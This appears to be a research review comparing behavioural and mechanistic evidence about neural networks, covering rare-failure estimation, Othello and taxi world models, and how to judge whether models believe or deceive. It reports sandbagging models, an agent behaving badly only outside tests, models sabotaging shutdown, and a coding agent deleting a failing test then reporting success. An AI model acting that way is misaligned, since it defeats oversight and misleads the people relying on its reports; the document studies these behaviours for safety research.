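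The guarantees are still far too weak to rule out rare failures. With a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy, the network could fail on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Testing it on 3,000 random inputs would usually give its accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points, though without certainty. The guarantees are weak mainly because every part of the network has small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover. These may do little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way, and over several parts this can make the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to using the method.

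### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to avoid this problem by estimating the effect of the unexplained parts instead of assuming the worst about them. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how much knowing a system's structure could help. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If researchers know the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three rates to get a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the separate rates takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

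But this calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A mechanistic prediction can therefore be much less accurate than an estimate from sampling, even when it is much more precise.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it deduces the average output from the network's structure. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 randomly chosen inputs. By sampling, we would estimate an average of 1, assuming those inputs are typical. A purely mechanistic estimator would change its answer only for the 100 inputs tested, because the network's structure gives no known reason for the same output elsewhere. Sampling gives the more sensible answer here, unless someone can explain why the network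 outputs 1.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average outputs at least as well as sampling does in the same computing time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. In a stronger version, researchers could also find the explanation with about as much computation as it took to train the network. ARC expects many of these explanations to be too complex for a person to understand, so an account could be mechanistic and predict well without giving anyone much insight.

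The best evidence for the principle concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Its algorithm estimates the distribution of activity in each layer from that of the layer before, without running the network on any input. It tracks averages, variances and correlations, and more detailed versions also track departures from a bell curve.

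A single unit shows why this can be efficient. Suppose it passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 1,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.02.

In networks with two hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the best versions matched the accuracy of sampling that used around 1,000 times as much computation. With four hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of 10 to 100. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The team proved that the advantage grows in proportion to width for a fixed number of layers, once the network is wide enough. The proof covers simpler activation functions than the experiments used.

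The algorithm also did well on rare events in four-layer networks. With roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples, its error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. Simple sampling with that budget would do worse than always guessing zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because the team had not optimised them.

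ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also reports mechanistic estimates that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, including random logic puzzles. But ARC says its method for networks relies on their weights being random. Activity in a random network stays close to a bell curve, so the method needs to track only a few departures from it. Training can make more complicated departures important, and the algorithm can't yet identify which to track. ARC hopes to identify them by updating an explanation at every step of training. So far, its results show that weights can be used to predict rare outputs better than sampling, but only in untrained networks.

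### Where internal knowledge has beaten sampling

Methods that use a network's internals have done better than simple sampling at estimating average outputs and rare events in wide, shallow random networks, and at estimating the rates of single tokens in trained transformers with up to four layers. These experiments don't show that such methods can do the same for a large trained model, or for behaviour that takes many steps, such as writing a harmful program or carrying out a plan. Barez and colleagues also think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the important failures that behavioural methods miss. For large models, the method of Jones and colleagues has the better record, as long as later queries resemble those in the test.

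Behaviour on new kinds of input is harder to predict from either behavioural or mechanistic evidence. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating how often a model behaves catastrophically over a distribution broad enough to include every input it could receive in use. A model that behaves badly only outside tests would then have a rate above zero, but the rate might be too small to detect without a method much better than sampling. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a method on a large model.

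A mechanistic account can still predict which inputs will cause a failure, even if it can't predict how often those inputs will occur. In the lava simulation, for example, researchers who found the agent's check for guardrails would have known to test the agent without them.

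## What has happened when behavioural and mechanistic accounts disagreed?

Disagreements between behavioural and mechanistic accounts are easiest to judge when both sides have studied the same networks, as has happened in a dispute over world models. A network trained to continue lists of game moves might keep track of the board, or it might only have learned which moves tend to follow which. Researchers who looked inside one such network found a representation of the board. Others tested the outputs of similar networks and found that many behave as if they had no consistent picture of the world they were trained on.

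### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data contained only the names of squares, with no rules or description of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games by championship players.

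On new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. This behavioural result rules out memorising whole games, but not subtler shortcuts.

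The team then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. A more flexible probe got 1.7% wrong in the best layer of the version trained on random games, compared with about 25% on the untrained network, so its accuracy wasn't just due to the probe's own ability to compute the board.

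Even an accurate probe doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe decodes. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word.

Li and colleagues therefore picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's activity until the probe classified the disc as black. If the network uses this board to predict legal moves, its predictions should then fit the altered position. The researchers counted the legal moves it left out and the illegal ones it included. It made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 when they scored its original predictions against the altered board. The figures were 0.06 and 2.59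 for positions that no legal game can reach, where the network can't have learned the legal moves from examples.

The researchers had to repeat the edit in each later layer, because the layer after an edit tended to change the disc back. Like GPT-2 small with its backup heads, the network can partly undo an intervention.

### A simpler code for the board

Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed, so they concluded that the network stores the board in a non-linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) concluded that the version trained on random games stores it in a linear form. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. Accuracy in the best layer rose from 75% to 99.6%.

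The earlier probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable, the colour of each disc. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. To recover its colour, a probe has to take the XOR of whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do that.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board much more simply, by adding a fixed direction to the network's activity in each layer. When they changed a disc's owner, the network made 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc, it made 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

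Nanda and colleagues then tested a further prediction of their own account. If the network works out legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. It usually did in the first half of the game. But from about move 30 the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. The researchers suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

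This finding, rather than any behavioural test, led mechanistic researchers to qualify their claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which proposes a definition of "world model", accepts that Othello-GPT has one but also uses various brittle shortcuts. It concludes that a world model may explain only part of a system's behaviour.

### Testing the same networks from outside

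Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. They illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because it could make an illegal move only after a column had filled up.

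They propose two stricter tests based on the state, which is everything about the present situation that affects what can legally follow. In Othello, the state is the board and whose turn it is. The first test takes two different sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The second takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network recognises continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Both tests use continuations many moves long, because two states can have the same legal next moves and differ only later.

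The team applied these tests to both of Li and colleagues' networks. The team also trained new networks on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after accounting for simulated traffic, and some from random wandering. In a further test, they added detours by replacing some of a network's chosen moves or turns with random legal ones. The table combines their results with Li and colleagues' figures for the Othello networks' legal moves and probes.

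| Network | Legal next step | Squares or intersections a probe reads correctly | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | Fully legal games or routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98.3% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 94.8% | 90.6% | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
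| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Taxi, random wandering | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

For the Othello network trained on random games, the two kinds of evidence agree. Li and colleagues found an internal representation of the board that affects the network's moves, and Vafa and colleagues found that the network behaves as one with an accurate representation should. Nanda and colleagues also analysed this network, so the behavioural tests support the best-known mechanistic result in the dispute.

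The network trained on championship games did much worse. Vafa and colleagues say that the two Othello networks perform similarly on the older measures, but this slightly understates the differences. The championship network made illegal predictions about 500 times as often, and the flexible probe misread about six squares per board in that network, compared with about one in the other. Both results gave some warning, but neither was enough to predict how badly the championship network would fail.

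The score of zero for treating identical positions alike may exaggerate the problem. The test counts a move as rejected if the network gives it a probability below 1%. A network that imitates experts should give low probabilities to legal but foolish moves. It might also reasonably give different probabilities to the same move when players reached the position by different openings. A network could do both and still represent the board correctly.

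The detours are better evidence because they test whether the network's own moves are legal. When the researchers replaced 1% of its moves with other legal ones, 66% of its games stayed legal throughout. At that rate, about 55% of 60-move games would contain no replacement, and nearly all of the network's games without replacements were legal. So only about a quarter of the games with a replacement can have stayed legal. In most games with a replacement, a single unexpected but legal move was enough to make the network play an illegal move later.

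### What the taxi networks knew

The clearest conflict is in the taxi networks. For the network trained on shortest routes, a probe could identify the current intersection from the network's activity 91% of the time, which suggests that the network tracks its location. The network also gave the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But it rarely treated two routes to the same place alike, and when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns, only 69% of its routes were valid.

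The results conflict less than they appear to, because the probe and the tests measured different things. The probe showed at most that the network encodes its location, while Vafa and colleagues tested what the network does with that location over the rest of the journey. A person can likewise know which corner she is standing on without knowing which streets lead away from it. Vafa and colleagues also didn't intervene on the representation the probe had read, so there is no evidence that these networks use it to choose their turns, which a coherent map would at least require.

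To show what the networks' mistakes looked like, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from each network's directions. They kept the real intersections and added an imaginary street only when the directions couldn't be followed without one. The map for the network trained on random wandering had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and many that would need flyovers. The researchers then added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's, and drew a map from those. It was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random slips. But the researchers constructed the network's map from its outputs, so it isn't evidence that the network contains a map with those imaginary streets.

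When the researchers replaced 10% of the same network's turns, all its routes were still valid, and when they replaced half, 97% were. This is hard to reconcile with a map as bad as the drawing suggests. The mismatch may partly come from the journeys the researchers used to draw the map. These were between randomly chosen places, and the networks did worse on them than on journeys like those in their training data.

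The strictness of the first test may explain more. For each pair of routes to the same place, the researchers generated 30 complete continuations, and the network failed if it rejected a single turn that it had accepted after the other route. If each continuation has 50 turns, the network has 1,500 chances to fail. A network whose judgements matched on 99.95% of turns would fail about half the pairs, as this one did. When the researchers checked only the next turn, this network passed every time. Its score of 50% is therefore compatible with a map that is right almost everywhere.

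The researchers' results for language models need the same correction. They gave models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it treated them as equivalent only 21% of the time. Each comparison used five further statements, and GPT-4 failed if its answers differed on even one. If the five were independent, its answers matched on about 73% of single statements. That is still poor given its perfect score on the full puzzles, though GPT-4 is now several generations old.

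Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks learn more of the underlying structure from random data than from purposeful behaviour. This is plausible, because random games and journeys visit states that experts and taxi drivers avoid. But there was also more random data. The random Othello games outnumbered the championship games by more than 100 to 1. The network trained on random wandering was about 17 times larger than the one trained on shortest routes, and was trained on 91 million journeys rather than 2.9 million. The network trained on routes with traffic was just as large and was trained on 31 million journeys, but it did no better than the shortest-routes network. So network size isn't the whole explanation, and the amount of data probably isn't either.

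### Orbits without gravity

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a network learns when it is trained further on a new task. Their main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

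They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = GmM/r²,

where m is the planet's mass, M is the sun's mass, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions for our own solar system were poor. Next, the researchers trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. In one set of systems, the formula made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and ignore the distance altogether. Five sets of systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. When the researchers gave a simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search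 found the right law.

A planet's acceleration is F/m = GM/r², so its own mass m cancels out, and no network could infer it from a list of positions. To keep the test fair, the researchers included two correct forces from every system they tested, so the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

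They used a similar method on Othello. They trained a network on game transcripts, then trained 100 copies of it on 100 examples each, in which every board had an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A copy that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.70, and a network with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained network was worse than the untrained one at giving different labels to different boards, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84.

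Vafa and colleagues think that such networks group together boards that have the same legal next moves. When they trained a network to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This makes sense because the original training rewarded it only for predicting the next move.

The result doesn't contradict the discovery of a board in Othello-GPT. It came from a different network, possibly a less accurate one, since the researchers say in one passage that about 90% of its predictions were legal and in another that nearly 100% were. The test also measures what a network learns most easily from 100 examples. A network might contain the whole board and use it to choose moves, but still learn a new task from some other feature that fits the examples. Vafa and colleagues describe their question as "a different yet related question"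 from whether a fixed network has a world model.

### An internal explanation of a behavioural failure

In the orbit case, later researchers accepted the behavioural result and tried to explain it by examining how the network internally represents positions (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the network had to learn from examples which intervals are next to each other. According to *From Kepler to Newton*, it never fully did, and so it lacked a map of space good enough for a law about distance to apply.

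The paper also reports that the amount of history a network can see affects which theory it learns. With a long history it tends to learn Kepler's geometry, and with a short one it tends to learn Newton's forces. A standard way of simulating an orbit shows why this might happen. If x is the planet's position measured from the sun, its next position is approximately

x(t + 1) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − 1) − (GM/r³) x(t) (Δt)²,

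where Δt is the time between observations. A network that knows the sun's mass needs only the last two positions to use this rule. A network that can see hundreds of positions can fit an ellipse to them instead, and never needs the force.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their network relies on a collection of task-specific shortcuts, partly because its force law varied from one set of systems to the next. But as they acknowledge, their method can only compare a network with a theory chosen in advance. A network that had learned Kepler's geometry would also do badly on a test of Newton's law. It might have no learned rule for predicting forces, so its predictions could produce a different formula each time. The outputs are therefore convincing evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had no coherent theory at all.

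### Whether the two sides disagreed

The researchers on each side often asked different questions. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues asked whether a particular network represents the board and uses that representation. Vafa and colleagues asked in their first study whether a network's outputs are consistent with the rules over many steps, and in their second what the network carries over to new tasks. A network can represent the board, use that representation for most of its moves, fall back on shortcuts late in the game and make little use of the representation on a new task. The findings about Othello fit that description, so they could all be correct.

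Some mechanistic evidence in this dispute also supports the sceptics, and some behavioural evidence supports the optimists. Nanda and colleagues found signs of a shortcut by looking inside the network. Vafa and colleagues support their sceptical conclusion by citing another internal study of Othello-GPT, which described its computations as a "bag of heuristics". The network trained on random games scored nearly full marks on the behavioural tests.

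Researchers still disagree about how to interpret failures. Millière and Buckner discuss linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what she does on a given occasion). People who know a language still make mistakes when they are tired or lose track of a long sentence. Similarly, a network might have an accurate map but fail to use it after an unexpected turn, in which case its mistakes would be poor evidence that the map is missing. But Millière and Buckner add that this kind of explanation needs independent support, since otherwise it could excuse any failure.

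Researchers have this kind of support for the Othello network trained on random games, because editing its internal board changes its moves as expected. They could test the taxi networks in the same way, by changing the encoded intersection and checking whether the next several turns suit the new location. If the turns did, the failures on detours would look more like errors in using a sound map. If they didn't, the probe's 91% accuracy would probably reflect information that can be read from the network but that the network doesn't use to choose turns.

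Anyone deciding whether to rely on one of these networks for directions can act on the behavioural evidence now. The network trained on shortest routes fails when drivers leave its route, and finding an accurate map inside it wouldn't change that.

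## Which evidence should decide whether a model believes, intends or deceives?

Part of the dispute over world models was about what should count as having one. Words such as "believe", "intend" and "deceive" cause more disagreement, because people who agree on everything a model did can still differ on whether these words apply.

In a good example from Smith and colleagues' paper on deception detectors, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro is given a prompt in which it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about. The President arrives and asks whether the documents are still secure. The model describes itself snapping to attention, then assures him that they are. The benchmark that supplied the prompt would count this reply as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt.

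Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. Whether a model's reply qualifies depends on what the model believed and wanted, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to believe or want anything.

### Belief as a pattern and belief as an inner state

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we understand one another by taking the "intentional stance", in which we treat a system as a rational agent and use its presumed beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. According to interpretationists like Dennett, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour well. Smith and colleagues take this view of language models. For example, a programmer may decide that Gemini wrongly believes he is using a different software tool. If he corrects this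 in the prompt and the code improves, the attribution was good.

Interpretationists think belief is tied to behaviour more closely than an illness is to its symptoms. A blood test could show that a feverish patient has something other than flu, but no brain scan could show that someone who beats masters year after year is a weak chess player, because being a strong player consists in playing well. Interpretationists think belief is more like chess strength in this respect. The relevant behaviour includes what the system would do in situations that haven't arisen, so a single answer proves very little.

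A belief of this kind need not correspond to any one part of the system. Smith and colleagues compare it to a chess program's tendency to play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks even if the program finds each one by searching through possible moves and has no component for them. If a model's deceptions were like this, a probe might find nothing they had in common.

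Jerry Fodor defended the main alternative, the representational view. On this view, someone who believes that the door is locked has an inner state that means "the door is locked" and has the effects of a belief, such as making her look for the key. Fodor thought these states were like sentences in a "language of thought". If the representational view is right, evidence about a system's internals can overturn a belief attribution that fits all its behaviour, because a system without the right inner state doesn't have the belief.

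*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for a more modest claim, that part of a language model represents some property of its input. Activity in that part must carry information about the property, the model must use this information in its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. The board state encoded in Othello-GPT seems to meet all three. Probes can read it, editing it changes the moves the model predicts, and after an edit it no longer matches the actual game.

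*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, which makes her account less general. One algorithm may use a representation successfully while another fails with the same one. Even without this problem, Harding's conditions wouldn't be enough for belief. A model can represent a locked door because it believes the door is locked, wants it locked, or is writing a story about it.

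The two views differ less in practice than in theory. An interpretationist can also use internal evidence, since it may show how a model would behave in untested situations. The views lead to different conclusions only if the internal evidence makes no difference to any prediction. One such case is Block's lookup-table machine, which would talk exactly as if it had beliefs. Developers are more likely to face a model whose behaviour in some important situation is unknown, and both views give them a reason to look inside it.

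### Chalmers's proposal

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a position between these two views. He argues that safety researchers need to know which propositions a model represents and its attitude to them, not just which concepts are active. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model that believes lenders often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

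Chalmers builds on a 1970s exchange about how to work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger. Chalmers adapts Lewis's version to AI. The interpreter tries to infer a network's attitudes from its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers hopes researchers will eventually build a system that keeps a running "thought log". For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

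Chalmers, unlike Davidson, lets internal mechanisms count directly, and he doesn't share Fodor's view that beliefs require a language of thought. He also partly agrees with interpretationists, since he thinks the meaning of "belief" and "desire" plausibly includes a system's tendency to do what it believes will bring about what it desires.

Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades, and no current method is close to achieving it. Each proposition needs its own probe, trained by someone who already knows when the proposition is true, and it isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, not whole propositions. A model's written reasoning comes in full sentences, but it is often an inaccurate record of what happened inside the model.

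He also thinks that "belief" has several meanings, and that arguments about which one is real belief are at least partly about words. He suggests that researchers define broader attitudes that don't require a mind. In this broad sense, even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. Researchers could then study a model's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. But readers told that a model has the "goal" of misleading its users will probably imagine much more than a thermostat has, so researchers would need to say which sense they mean.

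### Ability and trying

Claims about what a model can do raise a similar question. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They don't assume models are agents, so "trying" need not involve conscious effort.

A bad test result doesn't always show that a model lacks an ability. The sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues studied gave wrong answers but recovered their full performance after retraining, so they had the ability all along. To conclude that a model can't do something, researchers need evidence that it was trying, which could come from its behaviour or its internals.

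Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. To find out whether someone can recognise forged Ming vases, we could show him some vases or ask him what he would look for. Harding and Sharadin point out that a test of a model can likewise define success by its outputs or by its internal states. They treat the instructions before a conversation as background conditions, not as part of the model. The secret agent prompt may therefore show that the model can write convincing lies, but it is weak evidence that the model tends to lie when nobody has set up a story.

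### A rule for claims about intent

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) propose matching the wording of a claim to the evidence for it. They distinguish three grades of evidence, which the table applies to the secret agent.

| Grade | Claim it could support | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model contradicts the facts in its prompt in a certain share of replies | Results from a stated test and scoring method |
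| Functional | The replies leave readers with false beliefs | A consistent effect across wordings and settings, normally checked with people |
| Causal-mechanistic | The model contradicts the facts because it aims to mislead | Experiments that vary the suspected cause and test other explanations |

Researchers who lack causal-mechanistic evidence should avoid describing a model's behaviour as intentional. Behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model, and functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting its use. These grades of evidence don't necessarily build on one another, since a team could identify the cause of a behaviour without showing that the behaviour harms anyone.

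Gupta and colleagues support the rule with cases in which researchers claimed too much. One team reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and described this as self-preservation. Later work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task. Internal evidence can also mislead. When Gupta and colleagues tested published deception probes on honest text, the probes often wrongly flagged sarcasm and replies in which the model was only translating or reciting someone else's lie.

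One might object that people routinely attribute intentions to one another without evidence of this kind. If a shopkeeper regularly gives tourists too little change but never does this to locals, we don't need a brain scan to conclude that he is cheating the tourists. It seems unfair to demand more evidence for a language model.

One possible reply, which draws on Grzankowski's comparison of children with GPT-4, is that we need less evidence about other people than about models because other people are built much as we are. Millière and Buckner discuss a study in which GPT-3, an early language model, did about as well as nine-year-olds on tests of understanding false beliefs. Its performance fell sharply when another researcher made small changes to the tests that shouldn't have mattered.

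The reply explains why a few observations can be enough for a person but not for a model, but it doesn't show that judging a model requires internal evidence. The case against the shopkeeper also rests on a comparison, because he treats two groups differently in a way that benefits him. Gupta and colleagues would accept similar evidence for a model. Their third grade includes behaviour that keeps serving the same objective when researchers change the incentives, and the cause researchers identify can be a prompt, a training signal or an internal mechanism. Causal-mechanistic evidence therefore doesn't have to include a circuit, despite its name, and the objection is much stronger against a rule that required one.

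### Labelling examples of deception

The same difficulty arises in building a deception detector. Researchers can measure its error rates only on answers they have already labelled. But to label an answer as strategic deception, they have to claim that the model believed something else and wanted to mislead someone, which is what they hoped to learn from the detector.

A false or misleading output isn't enough to show that a model is engaged in strategic deception. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by how it looks. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play, may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs is trying to change what her opponent believes. Only the poker player is clearly deceiving strategically. To find out whether the dog is too, we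 could check whether it gives up or changes tactics when its owner is obviously sceptical.

A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. It has learned a response to a name, without necessarily wanting Alice to believe anything. If researchers test a detector on such models, good results won't show that the detector can identify a strategic liar.

Language models are harder to judge than animals for two reasons. First, we can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and then we can often infer what it believes from what it does. We cannot assume a model's goals in the same way, so we have to work out its beliefs and goals together. Second, a model that only chats does nothing except produce text, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no separate action to show which statement it believed.

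Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could label an answer as deceptive when the model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive, but any deceptive answer whose plan was unwritten would count as honest. They could also train a false belief into a model, but they would still have to check that the model had acquired it.

An interpretationist can partly escape this circle by varying the situation and watching how the model responds, which labels examples without using the detector. Smith and colleagues recommend such experiments and think strategic deception can be identified in principle. But these labels are available only where the deception shows in the model's behaviour. Developers most want a detector for models that behave well in every test, and a detector that works on the labelled cases may not work on those models.

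### A falsehood told in character

In the secret agent case, Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the scenario. It wrote stage directions for itself, as a novelist might. When they asked it who was likely to write prompts like those in the benchmark, it very often suggested an AI safety researcher or an engineer. When they told it that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. But when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it was very hard to get it to drop the claim. Prompts that told it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie.

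An interpretationist would want to know how Gemini would behave in other situations. For example, would it change its story as the guard if the President already had proof of the breach, and would it still hide the breach if the user stepped out of the story and asked about it sincerely? If it answered sincere questions honestly, we could predict its behaviour better by assuming it is writing fiction than by assuming it is trying to fool the user.

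On the representational view, we would need to know which inner states produced the reply. Researchers would have to find out whether the model represented the breach as real or as part of a fiction, and whether a goal of misleading the user shaped the reply. A probe that found "the documents are not secure" wouldn't be enough, because a model writing fiction could represent the same thing, just as a novelist keeps track of what is true in her story.

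Chalmers's thought log would ideally record whether Gemini supposed there had been a breach and had the goal of writing a convincing scene, or believed there had been a breach and had the goal of making the user think otherwise. Either could lead to the same reply. Nobody can yet produce such a log, so under the rule proposed by Gupta and colleagues, the transcript supports only the claim that Gemini contradicted the facts it was given.

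Suppose researchers knew how the model would act in every variation of the story, and which internal states were responsible. If they still disagreed about whether it had "really" deceived the President, they would be disagreeing about the word, and more experiments wouldn't help. At present, though, most of the uncertainty is about the facts. Smith and colleagues suggest reducing it by studying models that act as well as talk. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that every test passed, its actions provide evidence about its beliefs that a guard in a story can't provide.
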